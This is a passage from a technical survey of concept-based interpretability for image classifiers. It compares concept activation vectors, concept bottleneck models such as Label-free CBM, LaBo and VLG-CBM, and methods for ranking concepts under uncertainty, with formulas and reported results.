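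Every method reached 0.5 on ResNet-18, possibly because of the network's architecture. Little more than averaging and a linear map follows its last convolutional block, so almost any vector would score 0 or 1 there.

The results for correcting a model are more informative. Pahde and colleagues retrained the networks with a penalty on the squared sensitivity to the unwanted concept, (∇z · v)². On VGG16, the timestamp's share of the evidence for a prediction, as measured by a heatmap method, fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with Pattern-CAV and to 0.54 with the best of four filters.

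On ResNet-18, the pattern raised accuracy from 54 to 73 per cent when every test image had a timestamp, and the best filter raised it to 60. But the pattern also lowered accuracy on clean images from 84 to 76 per cent, while the filters lowered it by at most two points. On the brightened x-rays, the same network reached an accuracy of 74 per cent with a logistic-regression filter and 67 with the pattern. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals may correlate with the brightness direction, which is the weakness the table above gives for the covariance vector.

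### Why the two can look alike

Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) developed *FastCAV* as a faster substitute for the SVM. It takes the mean representation of the concept images and subtracts the mean of all the images, concept and random together. With n concept images and N random ones, this equals N/(n + N) times the difference of means, so it always points in the same direction as Pattern-CAV.

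They show that this direction matches the one from linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating two groups, if both groups are Gaussian and their entries vary equally and independently. Under those conditions, multiplying by S_ff⁻¹ does not change the direction. Linear discriminant analysis gives the same solution as the SVM when applied only to the images that determine the SVM's boundary, which are most of the images when the representations are very large.

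FastCAV was on average 46 times as fast as the SVM. On ResNet-50, FastCAV took 1.1 seconds per vector and the SVM took 135, with accuracies of 0.89 and 0.87. Across seven networks, the average cosine between the FastCAV and SVM vectors was between 0.81 and 0.90. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar TCAV results for ladybirds, with "polka-dotted" and "striped" ahead of "zigzagged".

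That seems to contradict Pahde's finding that the SVM separates images better and that its vector points in a different direction. The difference is probably due to the number of images. Schmalwasser and colleagues used 60 concept images and 60 random ones, while ResNet-50's representations had 341,197 entries on average. So few images provide little information about how all those entries vary together, and without that information a classifier can't reliably cancel a distractor. Even so, a cosine of 0.84 is an angle of 33 degrees, far more than the 13-degree turn that changed the zebras' TCAV score.

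Text-based methods usually have far more images per entry. LG-CAV has about two probe images for each entry of ResNet-18's last layer, and Text-to-Concept uses far more. With this much data, a filter can cancel distractors properly, so its angle to the pattern should be wider than in the FastCAV experiments, and the reassuringly high cosines from those experiments don't apply here.

### Softening the sign count

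A better direction doesn't cure the instability of the TCAV score, which comes from counting signs. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace the count with a smooth function. For each image they divide the sensitivity Sᵢ by its standard error τᵢ, which they estimate from the variability of the concept vector, and average the results over the class:

(1/m) Σᵢ Φ(κSᵢ/τᵢ)

m is the number of images, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and κ sets how sharply the function rises. A very large κ recovers the ordinary TCAV score. With κ = 1, each term is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming Gaussian errors and no prior preference for either sign.

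The four zebras had sensitivities of 1.0, 0.1, 0.5 and −0.5. If each has a standard error of 0.25, the terms are 1.00, 0.66, 0.98 and 0.02, and the score is 0.66. After the 13-degree turn, the score falls to 0.61, a much smaller drop than the one from 0.75 to 0.5.

The usual alternative is to average the scores from s separate batches of images. Setting κ = 1/√(s − 1) gives the same expected score from a single vector, with no more variance under the Gaussian model. Experiments that redrew a difference-of-means vector 250 times per setting on the bird photographs closely matched this prediction, and the ranking of concepts barely changed.

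Schnoor and colleagues also compared the scores with two reference directions. One was the difference of means over all the birds. The other averaged the differences of means within each species, so that it would depend less on which species have the attribute. The two directions could give quite different shares of positive sensitivities. As the number of images grew, the error relative to the species-balanced direction rose slightly for some of the smoothed scores, because there was less random error to mask the systematic difference. Smoothing accounts for uncertainty about the vector's direction, but it does not correct a "yellow beak" vector that partly represents certain species.

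The same correction could work for text. If the probe images have class labels, one could subtract each class's average from both f and the concept scores before computing S_fg t. This would remove the effect of grass being common in zebra images as a class. But it would also remove any concept that varies only between classes, which is a problem for stripes because nearly all zebras have them.

### Reading, testing and editing

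The filter is the better choice for finding images that show a concept or for supplying the values in a concept bottleneck. In the example with stripes and grass, the filter's output f₁ − f₂ equals s, while the pattern's output f₁ has a correlation of 0.71 with s. Pahde and colleagues also expect filters to suit bottlenecks, where a later classifier can compensate for a skewed direction.

A sensitivity test requires a pattern, so someone who has fitted an LG-CAV or Text-to-Concept vector should convert it to a pattern before multiplying it by a gradient. In general, no single vector is best on both measures in the LG-CAV experiments, because concept accuracy depends on how well the vector works as a filter, whereas concept-to-class accuracy compares the vector with a gradient.

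Removing a concept from a representation requires both vectors, the filter to measure how much of the concept is present and the pattern to subtract it. With f₁ = s + n and f₂ = n, the filter measures s, and subtracting s × (1, 0) leaves (n, n), which has no stripe signal. Removing the component along the filter instead gives (n + s/2, n + s/2). The filter then gives 0 for every image, but the stripe signal is still in the first entry and has spread to the second.

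Similarly, a concept can move away from the original detector's direction when a network is free to adapt. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found this in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, where they trained models with penalties on unwanted concepts. In most of their settings, a newly fitted linear detector could still detect the concept. Some edits also left information that a quadratic detector could detect but no linear detector could. A zero from the original detector is therefore weak evidence of removal until someone has fitted a new detector to the edited representations.

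## Concept bottleneck models without concept labels

A concept bottleneck has to measure how much of each concept an image contains, which is the job of a filter. Koh and colleagues trained a whole network to do this from labelled attributes. Later designs keep a finished network, called the backbone, frozen and put two linear layers on top of its representation h(x):

logits = W_F W_C h(x) + b

Each of the k rows of W_C is a concept vector, so W_C h(x) is a list of k concept activations. W_F holds the weight of each concept for each class. The designs differ mainly in where the rows of W_C come from.

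The product W_F W_C is a matrix, so the whole model is a linear classifier on h(x), written in two steps. The classifier can still work even if the concept names assigned to the middle step are wrong.

### A bank of concept vectors

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, fill W_C with vectors found beforehand. For each concept, they fit a support vector machine to 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without. These images can come from a different dataset than the classifier's, so nobody has to label the training images with concepts.

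The activation of concept i is h(x) · cᵢ / ‖cᵢ‖². This formula treats each concept vector separately, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe it as a projection onto the space that the vectors span. The part of the representation shared by two overlapping concepts, such as "zebra" and "striped", therefore counts toward both activations.

They then train W_F on the class labels. They minimise the classification loss plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights and the sum of their squares. The absolute-value penalty pushes most weights to exactly 0, as in SpLiCE, so each class depends on few concepts.

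If the backbone is CLIP, the text embedding of "stripes" can serve as the concept vector, and the labelled images are unnecessary. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the descriptions from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers". They collected the parts, properties, materials and broader categories of every class. These are the results with CLIP's ResNet-50 as the backbone:

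| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the backbone | 88.8 | 70.1 |
| Bottleneck, 170 labelled concepts | 77.7 | 52.0 |
| Bottleneck, concepts from text (206 and 527) | 83.3 | 60.0 |
| Same, with residual | 87.4 | 69.1 |

Concept vectors from text did better here than those from labels, but the text also supplied more concepts, and the labelled concepts came from a general list not written for these classes. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the vectors' source from the effects of their number and relevance.

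On skin lesions, a bottleneck with eight labelled concepts reached an AUROC of 0.947, against 0.963 for the original network. On a second set of skin photographs, the bottleneck scored 0.736 and the original 0.821. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe both results as matching the original, although the second is 0.085 lower. They didn't try concept vectors estimated from text on these images, and they consider CLIP unreliable for specialised concepts such as a "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

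### What the residual costs

The last row of the table adds a residual predictor, a second linear classifier that bypasses the concepts and reads h(x) directly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues train the bottleneck first, freeze it, and then train the residual to correct its errors. The logits become

W_F W_C h(x) + W_R h(x) = (W_F W_C + W_R) h(x)

Suppose V is the best linear classifier on the backbone. For any concept weights, setting W_R = V − W_F W_C makes the sum W_F W_C + W_R equal V. A bottleneck that gave "thorns" a huge negative weight for roses would not reduce accuracy, because the residual could cancel it. Training the bottleneck first avoids such weights, but the hybrid's accuracy is still not evidence for its concepts.

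Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the residual mostly changes the prediction when the bottleneck is wrong. They also warn that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient, which is when one would want to add it.

In one experiment, editing a model's weights improved accuracy less when the model had a residual. In each of ten cases, one class always appeared with the same object during training, such as a table with a dog, but without it in the test. Setting that object's weight for the class to 0 and scaling up the remaining weights raised average accuracy from 65.6 to 75.0 per cent without a residual, but only from 65.7 to 71.3 per cent with one. This is presumably because the model could still rely on the object through the residual.

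The residual interfered less with editing in a user study, where the concept vectors came from CLIP's text encoder. Thirty machine learning practitioners and researchers looked at the ten concepts with the largest weights for a class and removed those that made no sense to them, taking 34 seconds per case on average. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0 to 71.9 per cent without the residual and from 64.2 to 73.6 with it, while removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it slightly. So people can make useful corrections without knowing what the fault is, even when the model has a residual. With a residual, though, a weight of 0 no longer guarantees that the concept has no effect on the prediction.

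### Label-free CBM in four steps

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) fits concept vectors to CLIP's scores, because a CLIP text embedding can't serve directly as a concept vector in another network. This method lets the concept bottleneck design be used with any backbone.

The first step is to build a vocabulary of concepts by asking the language model GPT-3 three questions about each class, much like those that Nicolson and colleagues used for ImageNet. Several filters then remove concepts longer than 30 characters, concepts with a similarity above 0.85 to a class name, near-duplicates, and concepts to which CLIP gives low scores even on the best-matching training images. The class-name filter matters because repeating the name of a class doesn't explain why an image belongs to it.

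The second step runs the training images through the backbone and CLIP, then stores the representations and concept scores. This step takes most of the computing time.

In the third step, they fit the concept vectors. Let q be the list of a concept's activations over all N images, and p the list of CLIP's scores for it. After standardising both to q̄ and p̄, they cube every entry and maximise the cosine:

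sim(q, p) = (q̄³ · p̄³) / (‖q̄³‖ ‖p̄³‖)

The loss is minus the sum of these similarities over the concepts. Each term involves only one row of W_C, so minimizing the loss amounts to fitting one vector per concept, as LG-CAV does.

An image three standard deviations above the mean in both lists contributes 27 × 27 = 729 to the dot product, while an image one standard deviation above the mean in both contributes 1. Without cubing, the ratio would be 9 to 1.

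Oikarinen and colleagues tested the cubed cosine on the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, each of which stands for a known class. They compared each neuron's activations with CLIP's scores for the class names and checked whether the best match was the correct name. Averaged over four sets of images, the cubed cosine gave the correct name for 63 per cent of the neurons, and the plain cosine for 10 per cent. A third measure reached 77 per cent, but it isn't differentiable, so it can't be used for training.

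After fitting, they drop every concept whose similarity on held-out images is below 0.45, a hand-chosen threshold. This partly tests whether the backbone represents each concept, a check that text-based vectors otherwise lack. If the backbone doesn't represent a concept, no linear function of h(x) should be able to reproduce CLIP's scores for it. But the rule only tests agreement with CLIP, so a vector that reproduces CLIP's confusion between pacemaker leads and "wiring" would pass. In practice the rule removes few concepts. With all filters on, an ImageNet model kept 4,380 of its 9,087 initial concepts, and without this rule it would have kept 4,462.

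The fourth step trains the final layer on the class labels, with a penalty strong enough to leave 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. Accuracy is in per cent, and "sparse original" means an equally sparse layer placed directly on the entries of h(x):

| Dataset | Backbone | Concepts | Original | Sparse original | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 128 | 88.8 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
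| CIFAR-100 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 824 | 70.1 | 58.3 | 65.1 |
| 200 bird species | ResNet-18 | 211 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 74.3 |
| Places365 (scenes) | ResNet-50 | 2,202 | 48.6 | 38.5 | 43.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 4,505 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 72.0 |

Accuracy is two to five points lower than the original model's. Label-free CBM was the first concept bottleneck model to work at the scale of ImageNet, where the labelled design would have needed impractically many annotations.

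On three datasets it also beat the sparse original. This may be unrelated to whether the concepts are meaningful. Each concept activation is a weighted sum of all the entries of h(x), so 30 weights on concepts can use the whole representation, whereas 30 weights on the raw entries use only 30 of them.

A linear final layer makes errors easy to trace. The model misclassified one photograph of a strainer as a "poke bonnet", and setting the activation of "a hat" to 0 corrected the prediction. Other errors came from the final layer's weights. To stop the model from calling a grasshopper a cricket, Oikarinen and colleagues raised the weight of "a green color" for grasshoppers and lowered it for crickets. Five such edits changed ten of the 4.5 million weights, correcting the predictions for 38 validation images but making 17 others wrong. The gain is tiny, and they selected these five edits because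 they were beneficial, but few other ways of editing a network let a person predict the effect.

### Sentences chosen for the classifier

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, spend more effort on the vocabulary and none on fitting vectors. Their design, LaBo, works only on CLIP, whose text embeddings again serve as the concept vectors. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, and a second language model splits them into short phrases such as "black-and-white striped fur". LaBo then picks 50 phrases per class by maximising

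F(C) = α Σ D(c) + β Σ max φ(c′, c)

The first sum runs over the phrases c in the selection C. D(c) is high if CLIP matches the phrase with images of only a few classes. The second sum adds up the highest text similarity φ between each candidate c′ for the class and any selected phrase, so it is high when every candidate is similar to at least one selected phrase. A new phrase adds less to the total as the selection grows, so a greedy search, which adds the best remaining phrase each time, comes provably close to the optimum.

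LaBo also uses GPT-3's information about the classes, by starting training with a higher weight between each class and the phrases written for it. With one labelled image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4 per cent accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 51.7 for a linear classifier on the same CLIP features. With all the training images, the linear classifier was more accurate, at 87.4 per cent against LaBo's 85.7.

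The advantage of optimising the selection also shrinks with more training images. With one image per class, choosing the phrases at random from GPT-3's candidates gave 59.2 per cent, about four points less than the optimised selection. With all the images, random selection gave 85.1 per cent and optimised selection 85.7, so the final layer evidently then works nearly as well with almost any 50 phrases about a class.

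Many of the phrases describe things that can't be seen in a picture ("member of the daisy family"), and some are false. For example, one of the three most important concepts for the Barberton daisy was the Latin name of the dandelion. Yang and colleagues showed raters the ten images that CLIP matched best with a phrase. On average, the raters judged that only 14 per cent of these images showed what the phrase described, compared with 22.5 per cent for randomly selected phrases. The search tends to select specific phrases because they separate the classes, and CLIP seems to be worse at recognising what those phrases describe.

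### Finding directions first and naming them afterwards

A fixed vocabulary may contain concepts that the backbone doesn't represent. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) instead learns the concepts first and names them afterwards. It trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's embeddings of about three million web images, without using their captions. It then names each learned direction with the word, out of 20,000 common English words, whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to that direction. The strength of a direction in an image is the concept activation, and the same concepts are used for every later classification task.

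This bottleneck reached 72.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with CLIP's ResNet-50, close to the 73.3 per cent of an unrestricted linear classifier. Rao and colleagues also compare it with several other designs on the same features, but each design uses its own vocabulary, and the vocabularies differ in size. Adding concepts can raise accuracy regardless of what the concepts mean.

The directions come from CLIP itself, so the doubt is about whether their names are accurate. When Rao and colleagues removed "bridge" from the word list, two directions that respond to different kinds of bridge were named "prague" and "lisbon" instead. Naming also compares many words with one direction, and the modality gap distorts comparisons across descriptions most. In a user study, directions with a high cosine similarity to their name responded to more consistent images and had more accurate names than those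 with a low one. A low cosine similarity is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether no word fits the direction or the right word is missing from the list.

The concept names were good enough for Rao and colleagues to use them to correct a model. In the training set of bird photographs, landbirds always appeared against land and waterbirds against water. They trained a bottleneck with five concepts per class, then kept only the concepts about birds. On a test set without this link between bird and background, accuracy rose from 82.8 to 89.4 per cent overall, and from 71.3 to 86.6 per cent for landbirds on water.

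*Concepts from Representations* (2026) follows the same order but uses multimodal language models to summarise and score each extracted concept. It then rebuilds the image embedding from selected concepts and trains a linear classifier on the result. A model that is given example images isn't limited to a list of single words, though it can still describe a feature the images share other than the one the concept represents.

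### Why random concepts classify well

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove that the accuracy of a bottleneck can be nearly independent of its concepts. Fill W_C with random numbers from a normal distribution. Let w be the weights of any linear classifier on a representation with d entries, and let λ_max be the largest variance of the representation in any direction. If the final layer is free to choose its weights on the k random concepts, its average squared error in reproducing that classifier's output is at most

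λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d

The second case is easy to verify by hand. Take a layer with two entries and two random vectors, (1, 2) and (3, 1), and call them "purple" and "loud music". Suppose the right classifier is the stripe filter from earlier, (1, −1). Since −0.8 × (1, 2) + 0.6 × (3, 1) = (1, −1), a final layer with weights −0.8 and 0.6 detects stripes perfectly, but the resulting explanation is that an image is striped because it contains loud music and isn't purple.

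Any linear classifier can be written this way once there are as many independent vectors as entries in the representation. ResNet-50's last representation has 2,048 entries, and Label-free CBM used 4,505 concepts for ImageNet, so only the sparsity of its final layer kept the bottleneck from acting as a full classifier. The theorem also explains a smaller observation by Oikarinen and colleagues, who found that switching off all their filters raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 slightly, from 86.3 to 86.6 per cent.

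Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare designs at a fixed number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of nonzero weights per class in W_F. If "zebra" uses three concepts and "horse" uses seven, the NEC is five. To reach a target NEC, they start with a penalty on the final layer that leaves very few nonzero weights, relax it step by step until the NEC is close to the target, and then remove the smallest weights to match it exactly.

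On CIFAR-10, random concepts came close to the best accuracy when the NEC was large, and their accuracy fell quickly as it shrank. At an NEC of 5, with CLIP's ResNet-50 as the backbone throughout, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Design | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 200 bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | 67.6 | 29.5 | 18.0 | 25.4 |
| LaBo scores, sparse layer | 78.7 | 44.8 | 24.3 | 42.0 |
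| Label-free CBM | 84.1 | 56.5 | 52.9 | 31.4 |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6 | 65.7 | 59.7 | 60.4 |

The backbone, dataset and number of concepts per class are the same in each column, so this is the fairest comparison of these designs. The total vocabularies still differ, and a design with more concepts has more options when choosing its five. LaBo is also at a disadvantage because its own final layer wasn't designed to be sparse.

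In the same test with a different backbone, a ResNet-18 trained on the 200 bird species, random concepts reached 68.9 per cent at an NEC of 5, well above Label-free CBM's 53.5. Training on the species probably groups each one's images so tightly that five well-chosen readings out of 512 random ones are enough to identify it. A bottleneck with a small NEC can therefore still classify well with meaningless concepts if its backbone was already trained on the classes, as is normal when explaining a finished classifier. Any report of a bottleneck's accuracy should include the accuracy of a random bottleneck of the same size.

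A small NEC is also useful because people are often shown only the five concepts that contribute most to a decision, and these may not be enough to determine it. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights per class from ordinary bottleneck models for classifying birds, 49 per cent of Label-free CBM's predictions changed, as did 81 per cent of LaBo's. Only 0.12 per cent of VLG-CBM's predictions changed, but it had about five weights per class to begin with.

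### Boxes instead of similarity scores

VLG-CBM replaces CLIP's scores with the output of Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text descriptions. The detector draws a box around each thing it finds and gives the box a confidence score. If the score of a box for "red bill" exceeds the threshold, the image gets a 1 for that concept, and otherwise a 0. VLG-CBM drops concepts that never get a box, such as "loud music". W_C then learns to predict these labels from the backbone's representation, as it would with human labels. For more variety, the training data includes images cropped to a single box and labelled only with that box's concept.

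A box is more specific than a similarity score because it marks where the concept is, and a person can check that location. But Srivastava and colleagues query the detector only about the concepts that GPT-3 listed for the image's own class. A cardinal and a tern may both have red bills, yet if "red bill" is on the list for cardinals alone, every tern gets a 0 for that concept. The concept vector then learns to detect red bills on cardinals, or simply cardinals. Part of VLG-CBM's high accuracy with five concepts may come from class information in these labels, which a limit on the NEC can't remove. Querying the detector about every concept on every image would remove it, but would take much more computation.

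Later work on Label-free CBM also deals with location. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) describes one variant that predicts where in the image each concept is active and another that has separate concepts for the whole image and for its patches.

*AnyBottle* (2026) aims to reduce the number of concepts. It starts with a pool of unnamed directions, for instance from a sparse autoencoder, and an unrestricted "teacher" classifier trained on the same backbone. Each round identifies cases where the bottleneck and the teacher disagree, then adds the concept that best accounts for the bottleneck's failures. Training makes the first *k* concepts on the resulting list work as a classifier for any *k*, so the model can stop after a few concepts on an easy image and use more on a hard one. *AnyBottle* reports using fewer concepts than other annotation-free designs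 on six image and two text datasets, with accuracy close to the teacher's. The short list is easier to inspect, but its directions are selected for correcting errors and still need names.

### Bottlenecks with no training, and without CLIP

All the designs so far train at least the final layer on labelled classes, but Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025) do no training in *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*. They collect about five million noun phrases from image captions. For each image, they retrieve the 2,048 phrases closest to its CLIP embedding and solve nearly the same problem as SpLiCE, finding a few weights that rebuild the embedding from the phrases. The predicted class is the one whose name has the embedding closest to the rebuilt one. Users can remove any phrase or add new ones.

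To check the concepts, they ran the method on the bird photographs with the 312 human-chosen attributes instead of the five million phrases. Concept accuracy was 60.5 per cent, compared with 71.6 for a bottleneck trained on the labels and 45.6 for an earlier CLIP-based design that needs training. That is a respectable result for a method that uses no bird labels, but choosing among 312 relevant attributes is much easier than among millions of phrases.

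The classification accuracy is less informative. The smaller CLIP models have 512-dimensional embeddings, so 2,048 phrases can be more than enough to rebuild any of them. An accurately rebuilt embedding leads to the same class as the original, whatever the phrases mean. The sparser the weights, the more closely the phrases have to fit the embedding.

Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, object to using CLIP as a teacher. They argue that a bottleneck fitted to CLIP's scores describes the target model in terms of CLIP's measure of similarity and can inherit CLIP's faults, such as its tendency to make errors when a picture contains written words. In their view, this is not very different from replacing the target model with a CLIP-based one.

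Their alternative needs only a text encoder trained only on text. A small non-linear network m maps h(x) into the encoder's space, where uᵢ is the embedding of "an image of a" followed by the name of class i. Without using class or concept labels, m is trained so that the products m(h(x)) · uᵢ reproduce the original classifier's probabilities. On ImageNet, the mapped version of a ResNet-50 reached 75.8 per cent accuracy, against 76.1 for the original, and most of the other classifiers had similarly small losses in accuracy.

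The activation of a concept with text embedding c is then m(h(x)) · c, and its weight for class i is c · uᵢ, the similarity of the two texts. If C has the concept embeddings as rows and U the class embeddings, the logits are

m(h(x)) Cᵀ C Uᵀ

No final layer needs training. If CᵀC were the identity matrix, the concepts would cancel out and the formula would return the mapped classifier exactly, which is another reason not to judge the concepts by accuracy.

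Sammani and colleagues remove from the vocabulary every word that is part of a class name, a synonym or a broader category, and conclude that the remaining concepts are truly new to the model. But the training constrains m only through the class names. ImageNet has 1,000 of them, often more than the text space has dimensions, in which case any concept embedding is a weighted sum of class embeddings, c = Σ aᵢuᵢ. Its activation is then

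m(h(x)) · c = Σ aᵢ (m(h(x)) · uᵢ)

Each concept's value is a fixed weighted sum of class scores. "Striped" is active when the classifier gives high scores to classes whose names are close to the word "striped", much as CAST's vectors for new classes depend on the descriptions of known ones. A zebra standing behind a wall with only its head showing could therefore get a high value for "hooves". The method doesn't rely on CLIP to interpret images, but its concept values contain no information about the image beyond the class scores.

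### Which network a bottleneck explains

The designs differ in which networks they can read and in what gives a concept its meaning:

| Design | Backbone | Source of the concept's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM, labelled bank | Any | Example images |
| Post-hoc CBM, text bank; LaBo | CLIP | CLIP's text embeddings |
| Discover-then-Name | CLIP | The nearest word to a learned direction |
| Zero-shot CBM | CLIP or a similar model | Phrases that rebuild the embedding |
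| Label-free CBM | Any | CLIP's scores on the training images |
| VLG-CBM | Any | Detector boxes and lists for each class |
| CLIP-free CBM | Any classifier | Class names and a text encoder |

The designs that work inside CLIP are the simplest way to build a new classifier for everyday images when the backbone doesn't matter, because they don't need a map to another network, which could be inaccurate. Their concepts describe CLIP's representation, so they don't explain another model already in use.

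For an existing network, the realistic choices are a labelled concept bank, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM. Sammani's objection to the last two is partly right. CLIP or the detector determines what each concept means, but the vectors can only capture what a linear function can extract from the backbone. If the backbone doesn't encode text in images, no vector can fully reproduce CLIP's mistakes about that text, and the similarity on held-out images should fall. Koh and colleagues call accurate concept prediction necessary but not sufficient for explaining a trained network in terms of concepts.

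Label-free CBM isn't sufficient to explain the original network because it trains a new final layer on the class labels. That layer's weights show how one could classify images from these features, not how the original network does. On ImageNet, the bottleneck model is 72 per cent accurate and the original is 76 per cent accurate, so they must disagree on some images. Someone who wants to explain the original should train the final layer on that network's own predictions, as Sammani and colleagues do for their map, and report how often the two models agree, particularly on images the original gets wrong.

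Even then, a hospital's x-ray classifier would depend on CLIP or a general-purpose detector for the meaning of its medical terms. Oikarinen and colleagues advise using labels in such fields where they exist. A labelled concept bank needs only a few dozen images per finding.

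## Ranking concepts when the estimates are uncertain

Training a bottleneck's final layer on the target model's logits ranks the concepts for each class. The concepts with the largest weights for "zebra" best account for the model's zebra logit on the probe images. A sensitivity test also ranks concepts, by how much a small step along each concept vector changes the logit. A person looking for a fault will read only the top of either list, so a small error that moves a concept from 8th place to 80th can hide the fault.

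The ranking of concepts depends on which images and concepts the user supplies, and on how well each concept vector fits. The choice of images can change the ranking drastically even when people have labelled every concept by hand.

### One model, two sets of images

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explained the same scene classifier twice, once with probe images from ADE20K (19,733 images) and once with probe images from Pascal (10,103 images). The classifier was a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Both datasets have human labels for objects and their parts, so the study did not use a vision-language model.

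The simplest of the three methods predicts the classifier's output from the true concept labels, with a penalty that keeps the list of concepts short. The top concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20K, and "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. "Dog" was among the top concepts for a corn field with Pascal but not with ADE20K.

Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's images and in 0.5 per cent of ADE20K's. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little of the room, while ADE20K's show the whole bedroom. A regression can only find associations present in its images, and some of these come from the dataset rather than the classifier.

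The second method names individual neurons after the concept that activates them most. About half of the 123 neurons got very different names from the two datasets (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the supplement). For example, one neuron was labeled a pool table detector with ADE20K and a horse detector with Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both of the concepts they were named after, so neurons that respond to two concepts explain few of the differences.

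For the third method, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted labelled concept vectors for 32 fairly common concepts. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20K and 0.88 on Pascal. But the average cosine between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08, roughly twice as far from zero as is typical for two random directions in a layer of this size.

This result is a little less worrying than it looks, because the vectors are filters from logistic regression, and filters can point in very different directions yet give similar readings on the same image. Comparing the corresponding patterns, or the two vectors' readings on a third set of images, would show how much they disagree. A sensitivity test, however, depends on the direction itself, so two nearly perpendicular vectors can easily give opposite answers.

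Ramaswamy and colleagues also estimated how much of the classifier's behaviour can be learned from a probe dataset. They reset the classifier's last layer and trained it on the probe images to reproduce the original predictions. It matched 75.7 per cent of them with ADE20K and 63.7 per cent with Pascal. This layer used the whole representation, so a layer that uses only concept activations is unlikely to do better. The check needs probe images but no concept labels.

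They recommend probe images similar to the model's training images, but add that this is hard to do because so few datasets have concept labels. Text-based methods don't need these labels, so if the training images are available, CLIP can score them directly.

### Hard concepts and long lists

Some concepts are also much harder to detect than the class they are meant to explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on an ImageNet network's representation to detect each concept in Broden, and compared their average precision with the scene classifier's, after adjusting for how common each concept or class is. The median adjusted precision was 7.6 per cent for concepts and 37.5 per cent for scenes. One published method explained "bathroom" (43.3 per cent) with "toilet" (39.9), "shower" (18.8), "countertop" (12.6), "bathtub" (11.1) and "screen door" (9.6). The model probably doesn't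 use screen doors to recognise bathrooms, because they are so much harder to detect than bathrooms.

They therefore advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This strict rule can exclude useful concepts, because several weak cues can add up to a strong one. For example, a bathtub that the model detects only half the time could still help it predict "bathroom". A less drastic option is to keep the hard concepts but give them less weight.

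The list also has to be short enough to read. In a study with 125 crowdworkers, participants marked which concepts were present in a photograph. They found 71.7 per cent of the concepts present when they had 8 to check, and 56.8 per cent when they had 32. When they used the explanations to guess which of four classes the model had predicted, they were right about 64 per cent of the time regardless of the number of concepts, compared with 60 per cent for participants who saw ten example images per class instead. Most people preferred explanations with 8 to 32 concepts, and only 6 per cent wanted 64. A vocabulary of thousands of concepts is therefore useful only if the ranking puts the right few at the top.

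### An error for every concept activation

*Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called Uncertainty-Aware Concept Explanations (U-ACE). U-ACE estimates an error for each concept activation and accounts for it when ranking the concepts. It gives less weight to concepts that the target model represents poorly.

U-ACE starts from CLIP's concept scores, where the score for concept k on image x is a cosine, cos θₖ(x). For each concept, it then looks for the vector in the target model whose activations across the images have the highest cosine similarity with CLIP's scores. This maximum, cos αₖ, measures the fit. As in Label-free CBM, a poor fit suggests that the target model doesn't represent the concept.

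For each image, U-ACE combines the two cosines into an estimate of the concept activation and an error:

mean: mₖ(x) = cos θₖ(x) cos αₖ

error: sₖ(x) = sin θₖ(x) sin αₖ

The formulas come from the geometry of three vectors: the image, the description, and the target model's best imitation of the description. Let θ be the angle between the image and the description, and α the angle between the description and its imitation. The angle between the image and the imitation can range from θ − α to θ + α, depending on the imitation's direction. Its cosine therefore lies between cos θ cos α − sin θ sin α and cos θ cos α + sin θ sin α. The mean is the middle of that range, and the error is half its width.

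Suppose CLIP's score is 0.25, so that sin θ is 0.97. With a fit of 0.9, the mean is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and the error is 0.97 × 0.44 = 0.42, so the activation could be anywhere from −0.20 to 0.65. With a fit of 0.3, the mean is 0.075 and the error is 0.92, so the range widens to between −0.85 and almost 1.

These ranges are very pessimistic because they allow for the imitation leaning directly towards or away from the image, which hardly ever happens by chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions. If the direction of the lean were random, the typical error with 512 dimensions would be about 0.42/√511, or 0.02. The ranking depends only on the relative sizes of the concepts' errors, so dividing them all by √511 would not change it.

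At typical CLIP scores, U-ACE's error for a concept also hardly varies between images. As the score rises from 0.15 to 0.35, sin θ only falls from 0.99 to 0.94, so the error stays close to sin αₖ. A photograph too blurred for anyone to make out stripes gets almost the same error for "striped" as a sharp picture of a zebra.

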